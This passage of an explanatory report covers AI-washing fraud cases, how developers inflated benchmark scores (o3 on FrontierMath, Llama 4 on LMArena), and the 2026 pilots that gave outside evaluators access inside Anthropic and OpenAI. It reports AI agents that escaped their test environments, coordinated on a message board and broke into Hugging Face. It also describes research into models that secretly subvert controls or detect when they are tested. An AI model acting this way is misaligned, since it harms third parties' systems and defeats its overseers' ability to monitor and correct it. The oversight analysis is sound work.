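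TechSpot gave a different account, citing documents and employees' statements that Bloomberg had reviewed. It said engineers in India had coded projects by hand and been told to mimic AI-generated responses. One former engineer recalled being told never to mention their location or use Indian English phrases. That instruction could have been meant to make customers think they were talking to an AI, or merely to hide where Builder.ai's developers lived.

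The engineers who spoke to The Pragmatic Engineer feared for their careers, so they had a reason to defend the product. But they described its design in detail, and the company had shown the code generator in videos in 2024. It seems most likely that Builder.ai had both real AI and a large human workforce. It remains unclear how much of the work its customers thought the AI was doing.

Natasha also shows why a slow answer is weak evidence of hidden workers. One demonstration video cuts from the request to the finished code, but former engineers said the software had needed a few minutes to produce it. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that by 2024, people pretending to be an AI would have been slower still unless they used AI themselves. In that case, a checker would need the logs to find out how much the people and the AI had each contributed.

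Thorough testing of Natasha would not have revealed the overstated sales, but an accountant who looked into the call centre's invoices at Nate might have discovered the problem with the AI.

### Enforcement against false AI claims

Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". The Nate cases were the first AI-washing cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought under the second Trump administration, according to Leiva (2025). They rest on the same securities law as the earlier fraud cases. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, the SEC's cases against Theranos, Nikola's founder and Saniger each concerned a technology that allegedly could not do what the company claimed, or did it only by undisclosed means.

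At Kubient, an advertising technology company, the problem was a test result. Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to use AI to detect fake views of advertisements. When it offered shares to the public, it said KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data. If so, the company had no data to show an investor who asked for the evidence behind the 300% figure. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a sentence of a year and a day in March 2025.

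Some prosecutions that officials describe as AI fraud have little to do with the AI's capabilities. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold an AI platform, with inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue, CFO Dive reported. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the alleged methods were those of conventional accounting fraud. Anyone evaluating such a company should start by checking with its customers and its bank.

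Companies have often settled the SEC's AI cases without admitting or denying the findings, so courts have had few chances to decide how exaggerated a claim must be to count as fraud. Quinn Emanuel's review describes Saniger's case as the first over AI claims to head towards trial. If it goes to trial, a jury may have to decide what he meant by 93% to 97%. His lawyers could point to the conditions he attached to the figure, and prosecutors could point to the word "today" in the question he was answering.

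## AI benchmark scores obtained on developers' terms

Saniger's figure of 93% to 97% depended on which failures he counted and which customers he had in mind. AI developers make similar choices when they publish benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as 300 mathematics problems with known answers, with a fixed scoring method. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Buyers and investors use these scores to compare models they have no time to test themselves.

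A developer can publish an accurate score that still gives buyers the wrong idea of what they will get. In 2025, critics made complaints of this kind about OpenAI's score for its o3 model on a mathematics benchmark, Meta's score for Llama 4 on a public leaderboard, and private tests that several developers had run on the same leaderboard. No court or regulator has found fraud in any of these episodes.

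### Choices that change a score

Late in a project, a developer usually has several versions of a model and can choose which to test. It also decides how much computing the model may use on each problem, and models that reason before answering tend to score higher when they can use more. It can run a test repeatedly and publish only the best result.

Developers also choose the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The number of problems can also vary. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of technical trouble. A model that can solve 335 of the 500 scores 67%, but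 it would score 70% if the 23 omitted problems were all ones it would have failed.

These choices are reasonable for an engineer who wants to know the most a model can do, which requires giving it good tools and plenty of time. But a customer needs to know what the version on sale will do at the price offered, and may mistake the engineer's score for a measure of that.

Developers' own scores are often reliable. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its results closely matched the scores that developers had reported. But a multiple-choice test leaves developers few decisions about how to run it, so this agreement is weaker evidence that reported scores are reliable on benchmarks where models use tools or work for a long time.

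### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that can take a mathematician hours or days to solve. It kept the problems private so models could not learn the answers from the internet, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that o3 had scored "over 25%" in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each problem.

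OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 whose solutions it would withhold. It needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement, and even then it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. It explained this in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI admitted that the contract had never prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

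Access to the solutions mattered because a model trained on them could repeat the answers without being able to do the mathematics. In reply to the complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problems. The Johns Hopkins report that called Theranos's technology "novel and sound" needed a similar caveat.

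OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own results, published on 18 April. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the visual-puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, also found a large drop. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares its tests of the two versions.

| Benchmark | o3 as announced in December 2024 | o3 as released in April 2025 |
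|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, measured by OpenAI | About 10%, measured by Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 76%, or 88% without limits on computing | 41% at low reasoning effort, 53% at medium |

Epoch AI suggested that the gap on FrontierMath might exist because OpenAI used a better scaffold, used more computing power, or tested the model on different problems, according to a TechCrunch report that Business Ghana republished. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from a later version.

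The change of problems probably does not explain the whole gap. The released model scored 10%, which means it solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if the later set included all 180 of the earlier problems, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the model would have scored only 16% on the earlier set.

OpenAI said it had changed the model. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and everyday use. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 differed from the December model and had less computing power available. The ARC-AGI results support this explanation because the same organisation tested both versions.

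OpenAI had, in effect, used the name o3 for two models and sold only one of them. Chen had mentioned the heavy computing, and TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. A careful viewer could have expected the product to score less than 25%, but viewers could not have known in December that the product would be a different model.

ARC Prize's tests of the released o3 also show how much a score can depend on which answers are counted. At the highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. The puzzles it finished first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard. A developer that wanted a high score could have published the 82% and mentioned the missing answers only in a footnote.

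### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with no answer key. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players. On this scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. Voters do not know which models they are comparing, so a famous name cannot sway them, but the developer decides which version of its model voters see.

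When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had an ELO rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. That rating put it just below Google's best model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers soon noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

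LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised to please human voters (Willison, 2025). In those comparisons, this version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that a user found the released version in 32nd place after LMArena added it. Meta replied that it often experimented with different versions and had optimised the experimental one for conversation.

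Meta disclosed that the rating of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version". But it gave the rating in a sentence about the product's performance and cost, which encouraged readers to assume that the released model would do about as well. Meta could not truthfully have signed a statement that the downloadable model had that rating. Nikola's caption "in motion" was similarly misleading, because it was accurate for a rolling truck but implied that the truck was driving under its own power.

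Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was unhappy with Meta at the time, but LMArena's records support his main point.

The version of Llama 4 tested for the leaderboard behaved differently from the one people used, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in tests and on the road. Volkswagen's deception lasted for years because nobody measured the cars' emissions on the road with the right equipment, while Llama 4's lasted only days because anyone could download the released model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard.

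### How picking the best score inflates it

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested many versions on the LMArena leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million votes, covering 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It also used several thousand recent comparisons collected from the site to look for models that developers were testing under false names, and found 27 from Meta in the weeks before the release, and ten from Google. LMArena told developers how their private versions had scored and did not require them to publish the results, so a developer could release the version with the highest rating and withdraw the others.

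Suppose a developer tests several versions of a model that are all equally good. LMArena collects a limited number of votes on each, so each rating has a standard error of 10 points, and the errors are independent. Although each version's rating is right on average, the highest rating is too high on average, because picking it means picking the version that was luckiest with its voters.

| Versions tested | Average error in the best rating | Chance that the best rating is at least 20 points too high |
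|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 2 | +6 | 4% |
| 5 | +12 | 11% |
| 10 | +15 | 21% |
| 27 | +20 | 46% |

The middle column is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per version. That average is 0.56 for two versions and 2.00 for 27. The first few extra versions add the most. A developer with 27 equally good versions has almost an even chance of finding one with a rating at least 20 points too high, even though every vote is genuine.

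The gain from reporting only the best of several versions would often be smaller on a fixed set of problems, because similar versions tend to fail the same ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 similar versions may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. It also finds that, of 394 gaps between models ranked next to each other on another leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version.

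Private testing can also help a developer find a better model. Suppose that the true ratings of the 27 versions vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated version will then score about 28 points above the average one, and about half of that lead will be luck. Further votes after the release should gradually reduce the lead to about 14 points.

### The dispute over the size of the advantage

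Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage with a simulation, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, attributed the first figure to the spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

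The two sides disagree mostly about how widely the ratings vary. By the method used for the table, a gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, whereas LMArena's figure implies about 5.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. This suggests a standard error of roughly 10 points, much closer to LMArena's figure than to 65. Ten versions could therefore produce a gain of 100 points only if they differed greatly in quality, in which case most of the gain would be real.

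Four other models had ratings between those of the two copies, so a developer that published only the higher rating would have passed all four without improving its model. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, nine others ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the difference between the two copies was only noise, since their margins of error overlapped, but a developer that picks its best score is taking advantage of that noise.

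The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred developers. But LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the leaderboard, had published a policy the year before that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw. The policy did not mention testing many versions at once, and LMArena then promised to add this explicitly. LMArena also said that any developer could have done so, but Singh and colleagues found no private tests by university laboratories.

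LMArena first replied to the paper by saying that it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison was disappointed because the reply did not address the possibility that a developer had released the model with a high score and quietly withdrawn the rest. LMArena's later point about new votes is a better answer, but a lucky rating can still attract publicity in the first days after a launch.

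Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this. They began their study after noticing that voters were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. Like Hindenburg Research, they had a stake in the result, but other people can check much of their evidence.

The leaderboard also gave large developers data they could train on. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all its data. When the researchers trained a model mostly on such data, its share of wins on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as its judge, so the leaderboard itself might not show the same gain. The experiment does show that training on questions similar to those in a test can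 raise a model's score on it.

### The scores and the rules in late 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The ranking of models stayed much the same but their scores rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so faulty problems had probably lowered o3's scores too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest group, Tier 4. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and gives the limit on how much text a model may read and write for each problem.

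Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private ones is worth 2.4 percentage points. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared successive copies of the web page announcing Astra and found that the Tier 4 score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those figures match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so differences of four and then two answers would account for the changes. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models properly. Some of the changes favoured its competitors.

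OpenAI's page also carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". It reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. The higher score required a harness made for OpenAI's models that kept their hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize had measured both scores, so a customer could at least see how much the result depended on the harness. The public had to wait four months for a comparable check on o3's FrontierMath score from December 2024.

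A newer benchmark has no answer key for a sponsor to see. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and its developer cannot have trained it on the solutions because they did not yet exist.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has changed its rules since Llama 4. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the version it submitted is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The written confirmation is a representation, but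 unlike those in Nikola's merger contract, it concerns the product itself, and Arena can check it once the model is public.

Developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena shares the results only with them. The rules do not require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tried. When a developer runs a benchmark on its own computers, outsiders usually cannot find out how many attempts it made unless they work inside the company with access to its records.

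## What access AI developers give to outside evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators work in their offices and see some of their internal records. Before then, most evaluators had tested AI models from outside, much as Grossman tested Theranos by buying a blood test in a shop. Both developers still decide whom to admit and can keep confidential evidence out of what the evaluators publish.

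### Tests through an interface and reviews of internal reports

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and with independent evaluators including METR and Apollo Research. For o3, the testers received versions saved during training as well as release candidates.

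In most outside evaluations, the evaluator sends tasks to the model through an interface and reads its answers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way in June 2026. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) reported that the tasks were too easy to establish a limit, and that Mythos 5 solved some that no public model it had previously evaluated had solved. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of extra information that Anthropic had chosen to share.

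Evaluators also began to review developers' internal reports. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Testing a model could not have supplied this evidence. But Anthropic had written the report, so METR was mostly checking an argument the company had chosen to make.

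In May 2026, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic could have blocked some of these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret. A reader who sees three favourable reviews may not know whether the company blocked a fourth, just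 as a reader of a leaderboard may not know how many versions of a model the developer tried.

Few evaluators had even this much access. At the start of 2026, most still had only the access any customer has. Brundage and colleagues write that developers that granted more usually did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms were rarely public, and that these developers could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of the time on the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can give.

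### What the incidents of July 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the following month and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

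Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed within weeks that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. A victim might notice a break-in on its own computers, but it would need the developer's records to learn what the agents had been told to do and why they had done something else. Outsiders also could not tell whether another developer had experienced a similar accident and not disclosed it.

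The incidents strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and how staff respond to a warning, which an outsider can't learn by sending the model questions. Apollo Research added that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what such tests can show. Apollo Research stood to benefit from the argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

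That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same month.

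### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

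Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept a right to require redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. The company wanted evaluators to examine this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

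METR published its first large assessment under the new publication terms on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had begun the work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work, more than nine times what the average venture investor spends on a deal.

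METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR could afford to work without a fee. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

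Readers could not see much of the evidence for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

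Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as Walgreens trusted the reviewers from Johns Hopkins. METR has a better claim to that trust, because it examined Anthropic's records and noted the redactions at the top of its report. But other researchers can't check its reasoning without the missing evidence.

METR's access was perhaps most useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator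 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not have based that disagreement on Anthropic's private figures without permission to read them.

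Gyges had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR had too few people, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

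METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that friendships have not kept METR quiet, which is some evidence against the first objection. They don't answer the last objection, because METR works at Anthropic under an arrangement that the company chose to make, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each covering a different subject. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

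| Evaluator | What it will assess | What OpenAI agreed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records |
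| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internals |

The evaluators differ in how freely they can choose their questions. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that it and OpenAI have selected. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce will review tests that OpenAI has written. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

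Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A similar record would have helped people understand the Walgreens deal, where it took years of litigation to establish which tests the consultants had proposed.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

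Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it gives OpenAI some say over who examines its work.

The publication terms vary too. The next table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

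| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with continuing access | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| What the developer can have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
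| What the evaluator can tell readers about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay may be sensible if a report describes a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, but customers could then start using the model before they see a warning.

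Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish any results about such models. This restriction matters because the incidents that Holz described involved research models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could not tell the public.

Transluce could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Theranos's directors never had a report like this from somebody who had worked in the laboratory. How much the report helps at OpenAI will depend on whether the committee understands the findings and is willing to act on them.

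### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo Research can talk to some OpenAI employees, whom OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not yet approved.

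A second rule bars Apollo Research from publishing information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can report the gap if it finds it in the tool's records. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can't publish the engineer's remark, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

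Confirmation is useful because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Hindenburg Research heard second-hand how Nikola's truck film had been made, and it looked for more evidence before publishing. Like a representation, an attestation also commits the company to a precise statement that others can later compare with the facts. But if Apollo Research cannot verify the statement, its readers are relying on OpenAI's word.

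Under the rules, OpenAI also learns what the evaluators have heard, and sometimes from whom, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might decide to say nothing. Erika Cheung wrote to federal inspectors about Theranos without asking the company for approval, which Balwani seems unlikely to have given.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right lets the evaluator disclose refusals. If OpenAI declined to attest to ten statements, readers would know that something was missing and could ask why, even without knowing what the statements were.

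### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before announcing the pilots, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

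The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still share something company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge which happened here, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policies, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

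Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made other employees more careful about what they said to evaluators. Clear rules could make employees less afraid, because those on an approved list know they are allowed to talk. But the list protects only the people OpenAI has chosen, who may not be the ones with the most worrying things to report.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several safety researchers said the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that these conversations help evaluators find out what they have missed. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions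 unacceptable.

Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. The critics seem to be right on this point. An employee-like evaluator should be able to follow an unexpected lead to another team without asking the company for permission.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A company spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

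OpenAI's reply is fair but incomplete. An evaluator who reads a model's raw reasoning and the transcripts of its training may see more of that subject than many employees do. Such detailed access is useful for checking a specific claim, but less useful for finding a problem that nobody has mentioned. PFM's analysts asked detailed questions about Theranos's own machine, when the most important fact was that other companies' machines were running most of the tests.

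Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because the partners were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he also thought the pilots broke Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Giving outside evaluators access had already proved useful in October, when METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents internally. A narrow pilot could find more such problems, but it would provide little evidence about the parts of OpenAI that the evaluators were not allowed to examine.

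### The evaluators' minimum conditions

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had set out what they considered acceptable terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They published the letter on 18 September, days after the two chief executives' promises. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI developers should not own them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
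2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the developer's board without interference. Redactions should follow a time limit and serve only a few purposes, such as protecting privacy, security or critical intellectual property.
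4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a quarrel.
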